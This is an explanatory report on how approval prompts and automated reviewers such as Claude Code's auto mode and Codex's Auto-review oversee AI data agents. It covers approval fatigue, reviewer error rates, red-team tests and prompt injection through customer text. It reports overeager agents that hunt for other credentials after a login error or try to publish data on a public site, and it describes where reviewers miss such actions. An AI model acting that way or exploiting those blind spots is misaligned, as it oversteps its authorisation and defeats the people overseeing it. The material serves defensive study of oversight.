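The analyst knows what they asked for, so they are the best person to notice when a proposed change would do something else. But they may not know who else uses the data. Closing an order might remove it from the finance team's list of refunds to pay, and only the data owner is likely to know that.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from its output being approved. The analyst wants the work finished, so this favours having the data owner approve changes instead. But an owner who has to approve every change may start approving them out of habit.

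A reasonable division is for the analyst to confirm the purpose and for the owner to decide on effects that reach other people:

| Proposed action at the retailer | Decision |
|---|---|
| Query tables the analyst may read | Run without asking |
| Build a table in the agent's test area | Run without asking |
| Correct a few rows that only the analyst's team uses | Ask the analyst |
| Close orders in the shared table | Ask the analyst, then the data owner |
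| Add or remove a column in a shared table | Ask the data owner |
| Widen the agent's permissions or delete backups | Block |

For frequent changes, the owner can approve a rule in advance, such as allowing analysts to close up to 100 refunded orders at a time. When a change needs approval from both the analyst and the owner, the prompt should list what each of them needs to check. Otherwise each may rely on the other to examine the rows.

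### Two approval prompts for one UPDATE

To close the 40 orders, the agent writes the faulty UPDATE from the earlier example, which would change all 40,000. A poor approval prompt would look like this:

```text
Allow the agent to run this command?

UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed'
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM refund_list);

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Refuse]
```

Even somebody who reads SQL would probably allow this, because the fault is visible only to a person who remembers that the list's column is "order_no". A good prompt for the same command shows its effect:

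```text
Close refunded orders?

Your request    "Close the 40 refunded orders on my list"
Data            Live orders table, also used by Finance
Rows affected   40,000 (your list has 40)
                39,960 of these orders are NOT on your list

Examples        Order    On list   Status now   Status after
                10021    yes       refunded     closed
                10022    no        shipped      closed
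                10023    no        open         closed

To undo         Old statuses are saved for 30 days.
                "Restore" puts them back.

[Refuse]   [Edit]   [Show query]   [Close 40,000 orders]
```

The numbers and examples in an approval request must come from software that tried the change on a copy of the data. If the agent wrote the summary, it would probably describe what it meant the command to do, such as close 40 refunded orders, even if the command would do something else.

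The examples in the prompt should also start with any orders that aren't on the list. If the command would close the 40 listed orders and one other, three rows picked at random would include the unlisted order only about 7% of the time.

A limit on affected rows would block this change without asking anyone. The approval prompt is more useful when there is no expected number to compare with, for example when the analyst asks the agent to close "old" orders and has to judge whether 6,000 orders is plausible.

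Most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and classes user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A short command can be especially hard to judge when it runs a script or a stored database routine, such as one called "monthly_cleanup", because approving the command also approves everything the script or routine contains.

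In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts help with actions that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into "report.csv". When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the recipient and file name both look fine.

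They divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
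| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The best design cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Most of the gain came from simply giving people the information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per design, the adjusted difference from the plain log could range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. People using each of the two designs approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

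Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. The researchers also wrote the consequence statements in advance. In a separate test, their software detected 89% of the violations, and a prompt can't include a warning about a consequence the software missed.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested how often people stop a dangerous action during a longer coding session. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), it gives the results as a reason to change how its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission. The new default replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions.

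A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The developer Simon Willison points out that it would still have allowed the other 11%.

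People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many harmless prompts. But the article doesn't specify whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

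With this many testers, the 13.6% is unlikely to be off by more than about two percentage points through chance. It is less certain that the figure applies to an analyst and a database.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something. An analyst who would have to explain why 40,000 orders are closed has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

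The commands in the study were also not database queries, and they were clearly dangerous. The faulty UPDATE looks quite ordinary, so people shown only its text could do even worse than the testers did. They could do much better if they also saw in the prompt that 39,960 orders are not on the list. The study supports the claim that people miss dangerous commands in the usual kind of prompt, but 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular data team.

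Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and customers can run the agent for longer if it interrupts them less often. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused or the automated reviewer blocked in this experiment, so the comparison is incomplete. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a moderate bias in the design probably wouldn't reverse it.

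In two smaller experiments, people stopped far more unsafe actions:

| Experiment | Unsafe prompts per person | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: coding session | 1, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues: consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan: approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 people read a plain-language description of each action and decided whether to allow it. The unsafe actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some of these unsafe actions were fairly welcome. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and without that action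 the share of unsafe actions the group stopped rises to 68%.

These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but people can refuse when prompts are readable and bad requests are common. Most requests in ordinary work are safe, so Anthropic's test is more realistic in that respect.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

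The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch unsafe actions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts should be refused. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve the other 97%. A reviewer who refused 30 prompts at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only about one of the 30 bad ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, a researcher has to know which actions were unsafe, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

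By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) to run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing every Python command. Such rules are almost as broad, because a Python script can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

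These users have stopped reviewing many actions altogether, even if most of those actions are safe. Some of them probably work in an isolated environment, where mistakes do little harm and a broad rule is sensible. For a data agent, the equivalent would be clicking "always allow" on a tool that runs any SQL, which is much harder to defend if the tool can write to the company's database.

Surveys suggest that developers know they don't always read permission requests closely. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, so the average approval rate may not show that people pay more attention to the actions that matter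 most.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, perhaps because the first group uses agents in riskier ways. A data team should therefore not assume that an expert who reviews queries well will also review approval prompts carefully, or that warning people about past accidents will make them more careful.

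Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each, with 7 out of 10 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These sessions are closer to data work than the experiment is, but users chose their own mode, so the difference could come partly from the kinds of work people do in each. The flagged sessions also may not resemble the rest.

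### Approving the plan instead

Under plan approval, a person must approve the agent's whole plan before the agent starts. For the refund task, the plan might be to match the uploaded list to the orders table, close the matching orders, and report how many changed.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more attentively. A plan usually comes when the user is still thinking about the task, and it describes in ordinary language what will happen.

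The 39% doesn't show that people are good at finding dangerous plans. A user may reject a plan because it is too complicated, leaves out a feature or gives them a better idea. Plans may also deserve rejection more often than single commands. Anthropic did not put dangerous steps into plans to see how many users noticed, so the 39% and the 13.6% are not comparable.

Approving a plan also doesn't control how the agent carries it out. At the retailer, the plan to close 40 refunded orders is what the analyst wants, but the faulty UPDATE appears later. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Plan approval could catch a wrong definition of "refunded", but the UPDATE would still need a separate check of what it changes.

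For long tasks, a check partway through can help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares this with confirmation at the end, which it describes as the usual practice. According to Salerno and colleagues, the study's 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. A good time for a data agent to ask for confirmation would be after it has chosen the tables and definitions but before it builds ten charts from them.

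### How agents may weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that repeated prompts do more than tire people, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so the person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Since the agent is usually right, the shortcuts seem to work. The person also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to recognise an error. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more reliable system leaves its operator less prepared for its rare failures.

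They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains the system on them, the system may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that leave out awkward details.

Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about attention within one session. The claim about lost skills relies mostly on studies of other work, including essay writing, and the training loop is a hypothesis. None of these studies followed analysts over months to see whether they got worse at judging queries.

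One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise such actions well. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools would solve the problem, and they recommend several such tools. But they doubt that an interface can make up for long hours or for targets that reward quick approval.

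For data agents, the argument about losing skills applies more strongly to the data team than to the analyst. An analyst who never wrote SQL has no SQL skills to lose. But if the retailer's engineers also stop writing queries, soon nobody may notice when a column name belongs to the wrong table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that experts regularly do some of the work without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks.

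### Fewer approvals, better placed

Asking less often leaves more time for each decision. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100 prompts with a short description would take about 27 minutes to answer, and 100 that state the consequence would take 55. If only five of the 100 actions change shared data, detailed prompts for just those five would take less than three minutes. Many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also wanted the agent to ask selectively, with 65% wanting it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when its instructions were ambiguous.

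Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them more careful, however. In one arm of Yan's experiment, a model handled eight safe actions itself and sent people the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They stopped 54% of those seven, slightly less than the 60% stopped by people who had to approve all 18 actions. The sessions were short, so fatigue probably had little time to develop, but the result doesn't support the idea that a shorter list is enough.

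In another arm, people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the share of excessive actions that people stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action. Choosing "ask" seems to have felt like a precaution, but it only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked.

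The better reason for fewer approval prompts is that permissions and staged writes can stop many bad actions, and the data owner can rule out others completely. A person then has to decide only what the software can't, such as whether the analyst really wants to close 6,000 old orders. Software should not turn a series of past approvals into a permanent permission because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, those approvals may reflect fatigue.

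The company can also check whether people actually review the proposals that still need approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to decide and how often they edit or refuse proposals, and testing whether they notice incorrect proposals that the software will block even if approved. If people approve proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows.

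Anthropic has moved furthest towards removing routine prompts. In October it announced that the automated reviewer would become the default in most of its Claude apps, beyond Claude Code. But in its August article, it recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An UPDATE to the retailer's live orders table deserves the same care.

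## Automated reviewers that approve or block actions

An automated reviewer handles the approval prompts that people tend to click through. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic announced as a trial in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic built it for programmers, and most of the evidence comes from coding, but some companies also use it with their data. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a healthcare company, Garner Health, that gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to the company's Snowflake data warehouse.

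### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's documentation sets out a fixed order for each action:

1. Software compares the action with the rules that the user or company has written. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule brings up an approval prompt, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the software allows most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the agent's working folder.
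3. Everything else goes to the reviewer.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason.

Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command. If these rules applied, the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.

The exception for the working folder makes sense for programmers, who can usually see and undo file edits through version control. A database table rarely has a history like that, so a data team shouldn't copy the exception for database writes.

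The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model gets the same information again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little time overall.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or tool outputs.

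Anthropic's engineers left out the agent's explanations so that it couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. They left out tool output mainly because it can contain hostile text. When they tried including both, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When they gave it only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

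This design can miss mistakes in data work. The mistake in the faulty UPDATE from the earlier examples is visible only to someone who knows that the column in the uploaded list is named "order_no". The agent may have seen that name when it looked up the table, but the reviewer doesn't receive the result. The query also looks like what the analyst asked for, so the reviewer would probably allow it.

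A data team can partly fix this, because Claude Code lets a company's own software attach a note to a tool's result for the reviewer. After a dry run, the retailer's software could add "40,000 rows affected, 40 on the list", which would give the reviewer a reason to block the real change. Claude Code already does something similar for programmers. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the reviewer.

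### What it refuses

The reviewer applies its own rules in four levels, which Anthropic's configuration guide describes. The examples here are for the retailer.

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the action even if the user asked for it | Sending customer records to an outside website |
| Soft deny | Blocks the action unless an exception or a specific request applies | Deleting a shared table |
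| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | Deleting tables in the agent's test area |
| Specific request | Clears a soft deny if the user named exactly this action | "Delete the table orders_2019" |

A general request such as "clean up the old tables" doesn't count as permission to delete a particular table. The only built-in hard deny blocks sending private data or secrets outside the company, and companies can add more. To carry out a hard-denied action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

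Even a hard deny depends on a model recognising the action, because these rules are ordinary sentences that the reviewer interprets. But software applies the deny rules in step 1 before the reviewer runs, and neither the user's request nor the reviewer's judgement can override them. A company that wants to be certain the agent never calls a particular tool should use one of those. The reviewer also enforces instructions in the conversation, such as "don't touch the orders table", but these are weaker because it may lose them when the software shortens a long conversation to save space.

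For data teams, the most useful setting is probably the list of sensitive locations, where a company can name the databases that hold personal or confidential data and the people who may see each one. The reviewer then blocks attempts to open those databases or send their contents to anyone else. Database permissions are still needed, but the reviewer can also block actions outside the database, such as posting a downloaded table in a Slack channel.

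### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent keeps running and receives the reason for the block, along with an instruction to find a safer way without working around it. A mistaken block therefore usually requires one extra attempt. If the reviewer doesn't return a decision, for example because its check times out, Claude Code blocks the action.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. The user can also look through a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

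During an unattended run, nobody is available to approve an action. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when the run reached either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which could lead a data agent to make an error that nobody notices. Suppose the retailer's agent updates a copy of the refunds table every night and then calculates net revenue. If the reviewer blocks the update, the agent might use yesterday's copy and produce a report that looks normal, so the report should list every blocked action.

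### The change of default since October

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now lists automatic approval as the default in the browser side panel of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The *Release notes* for the apps, which run to 6 November, don't mention the change, so it is less clear whether it has reached the other apps.

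Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, including for companies that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. In August, auto mode was the default only for individual and Team plans. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for protected health data still start with manual approval, and administrators at other organisations can switch auto mode off.

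### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Auto-review checks the agent's requests to act outside those limits.

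| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Those that no fixed rule or exception has settled | Those that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly at the edge of the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, agent's actions, standing instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, relevant actions and tool output |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
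| At the limit | Approval prompts return | The agent's current turn stops |

According to OpenAI's help page *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look up information without changing anything, but rarely does. A user can approve one retry of a blocked action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if company policy forbids the action.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those and blocked seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven blocked cases and asked the user in the other three.

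Most of the reduction in work comes from the sandbox. A data agent could get the same benefit from a test area where it can build tables freely, with a reviewer checking anything that leaves it. But the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the test area, so if that area includes the live orders table, a bad update will go through.

### False blocks and misses

Anthropic's engineering post from March gives error rates for each stage of auto mode's reviewer:

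| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 actions would have slightly under one false block on average. However, the ordinary actions came from Anthropic's own staff, so a company that hasn't configured the reviewer with a list of trusted internal services should expect more false blocks.

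The 17% is more worrying. An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, usually because the agent is trying to finish the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hits a login error and searches for other credentials, much as the agent at PocketOS did. The 52 cases came from real sessions, but with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. They also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so any that nobody noticed are missing. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the rate may have changed.

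In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The same mistake could happen if an analyst asks a data agent to "tidy up the refunded orders" and the agent deletes them. Because the request and the deletion involve the same orders, the reviewer might treat the request as consent.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested a later version of the reviewer in a two-week project. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment. Apollo retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

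That total includes the attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements. Among the attacks it had not used, the reviewer now caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks also started at 12%, the new rate would be 12 × 0.5 + 88 × 0.02, or about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

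OpenAI's tests had similar results. Auto-review approved 99.1% of actions that users had also approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct blocks, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of actions in three categories of attack that involved running hostile code or sending data out. The last figure fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues added categories such as destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because the harm was minor, and that researchers often agreed. But deletion and tampering are the categories most like a damaging database change, and even a small wrong edit to a database can spoil a quarterly report.

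### Harm in real sessions

There is no good evidence from ordinary use, which makes the test results more important. The best available is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode also had lower rates at every other level of severity.

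The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 6.3% and 2.4% would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and a model's grades can be wrong. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode doesn't increase harm, but weak evidence that switching to it would cut a data team's serious accidents by more than half.

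### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as text in the same input. It can usually tell them apart, but nothing guarantees that it will, so an agent may follow a sentence in a record that reads like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

This matters for data agents because many of the records they read contain text written by outsiders, such as customers' order notes, product reviews and support messages. If the retailer's analyst asks why customers returned their goods, an agent that can log in to the database has to read text from thousands of strangers who can't. Even with pass-through access, the agent could use the analyst's rights for something the analyst never asked for.

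Auto mode has two defences. The first scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning to anything suspicious. The second is a reviewer that doesn't receive tool output and judges whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. Auto-review's reviewer does receive tool output, which gives it more context but can also expose it to hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead this reviewer into approving commands.

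Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs tested both with 72 scenarios, running each scenario ten times. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

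The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the zero that Anthropic presents as a success for auto mode is very little evidence of what the reviewer adds. The clearest sign that a reviewer helps is in OpenAI's row, where Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

A result of zero also doesn't show that the risk is zero. Ten runs of the same scenario are not ten independent tests, so this calculation counts only the 72 scenarios. If 2% of such scenarios could succeed, a test of this size would still find none about 23% of the time. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, without the protections that either company builds into its browser products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

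The scenarios involved irreversible harm such as leaked data and financial fraud. A hidden instruction could instead make the agent leave some complaints out of a summary. The agent would take no unusual action, so the reviewer would have nothing to block. The simplest protection is to keep outsiders' text away from tasks that don't need it. An agent calculating net revenue doesn't need to read order notes, so the retailer can leave that column out of the agent's permissions. When a task does need the text, the retailer can run the agent without permission to change data or send messages.

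### Willison's objection

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but objects that it missed 11% of dangerous commands in the tester study. He also wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a harmful step that looks like routine setup. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

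The difference between a reviewer and a hard limit grows when an agent attempts a harmful action repeatedly. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of attempts, and the agent makes one attempt in each of 20 sessions. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. If the agent's account has no permission for the action, the chance is zero as long as the permission system works and the agent can't find another credential. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI don't expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide "deterministic guarantees".

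But hard limits can't prevent every mistake. To close 40 refunded orders, the retailer's agent needs permission to change the orders table, and that permission also lets it close the wrong orders. A reviewer can check for that mistake by comparing the change with the request. Willison's argument is therefore a good reason to remove every permission the agent doesn't need before switching on a reviewer, but a weaker reason to do without one.

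### What a reviewer can recognise in data work

Automated reviewers work best when the danger is visible in the action itself. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. It would probably respond the same way if a data agent tried to export a customer table to a public page, because the command names the destination.

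| Action by the retailer's agent | Would the reviewer stop it? |
|---|---|
| Publish the customers table on a public site | Probably |
| Send payroll figures to the sales team | Probably, if the company has listed payroll as sensitive and named who may see it |
| Close 40,000 orders instead of 40 | Probably not, unless a dry run supplies the row count |
| Report net revenue without subtracting refunds | Almost certainly not |

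The reviewer checks whether an action is safe and authorised, and the query behind the last row is both. Finding the mistake in that query requires a different check, such as a second model that compares the query with the company's definition of net revenue. A data team that replaces approval prompts with auto mode should therefore expect about as many wrong answers as before.

Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes production changes, and its browser guide extends this advice to actions involving money, important files and messages sent in the user's name. Some customers Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

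An ask rule can ensure this review happens, because software applies it before the reviewer runs. Rules about the wording of SQL are unreliable, so the retailer should put the ask rule on a separate tool for changing the orders table and remove write permission from every other route to the database.

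## Human review of the agent's work and results

If neither the automated reviewer nor the automatic tests catch a mistake, such as refunds missing from net revenue, a person has to find it in the finished work. Recent experiments suggest that people usually check an agent's work, but often in ways that cannot reveal the mistake.

### What a reviewer can inspect

| Material | What it can reveal at the retailer | What it can hide |
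|---|---|---|
| The answer | Net revenue far above what the analyst expected | A plausible error, such as 160 instead of 140 |
| The assumptions | The agent used each customer's current segment | Choices that the agent made without listing them |
| The query | No join to the refunds table | A column whose name is misleading |
| Intermediate tables | Three rows for two orders after a join | Orders that an earlier filter removed |
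| The log of steps | The agent couldn't open the refunds table and carried on without it | A step that the agent recorded wrongly |

*Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) points out that an answer can accurately describe the rows it is based on and still be wrong, because those rows may already lack relevant records. A reviewer can see the whole calculation in the query, but only if they can read SQL and know the tables. Intermediate tables require less expertise, since almost anyone can see that the same order appears twice.

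People choose among these materials according to their background. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) summarises a study in which Gu and colleagues (2024) watched 22 analysts check AI-generated analyses. Analysts who were comfortable with code read it, while others relied on plain-language explanations or went back to the original data when they couldn't tell where an intermediate result came from.

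### Business users checking an analysis

Many people who use data agents can't read the agent's queries, so they depend on its explanations. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well that works with ten people in marketing, sales or business development who regularly used data but had no professional programming or data science experience. Each participant reviewed eight AI-generated analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary TV company.

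The conditions favoured careful checking. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations beforehand to match the hidden code. They warned participants in a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes, had them restate each method in their own words, and gave the three best reviewers a bonus worth 75% of their base pay.

Even so, only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some of the serious ones. One analysis of what caused sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. Most participants missed this, although it takes no technical knowledge to see that holidays affect sales. They were better at noticing faulty logic than omissions. This is a problem for reviewing data agents' work, because a query that leaves out the refunds table contains nothing that looks wrong.

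Clearer formatting helped people notice one simple flaw. The AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu split the explanation into separate steps, and eight of nine noticed. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks, perhaps by making people think harder, since the flaws participants found in those tasks had little to do with the alternatives. With only nine people per version, this is weak evidence at most.

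The analyses came from Llama 3.1, an old model, and a newer one would make fewer of these mistakes. But the experiment measured how well people find flaws, and there is no reason to think they have improved since. The mistakes newer models still make are probably harder to spot.

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), even SQL-literate users who worked with AI-generated queries ended up with less accurate queries than people who wrote their own. One possible explanation is that checking the AI's queries didn't help them. The paper proposes giving both groups queries with known errors to test whether AI users miss more of them.

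### Where checking breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work and recorded how people responded. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python programming, each used the agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed them despite containing an error in the other two. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functionality. Before submitting the code, they could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

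There were 71 usable tasks with a silent error. The table shows how far the participants got in them.

| Stage | Tasks | Why others stopped before it |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 | Six relied on those tests alone |
| Checked a risk tied to the task's requirements | 40 | In 23, the checking was generic, such as rerunning an example |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 | Five examined a plausible but unrelated risk |
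| Recognised the error | 30 | Five misread the evidence |
| Fixed the error | 26 | Four recognised it but didn't manage to fix it |

Participants fixed two more errors by other means, at least one by reading and editing the code directly. This brought the total fixed to 28 of 71, or 39%.

Most of the loss comes between the first two rows. A rule that everyone must check the agent's work would have changed at most six of these tasks, because people were already checking in the other 65. Some had asked the agent to "check" its own code without specifying what to look for. One participant told the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs) and left it to decide what they were.

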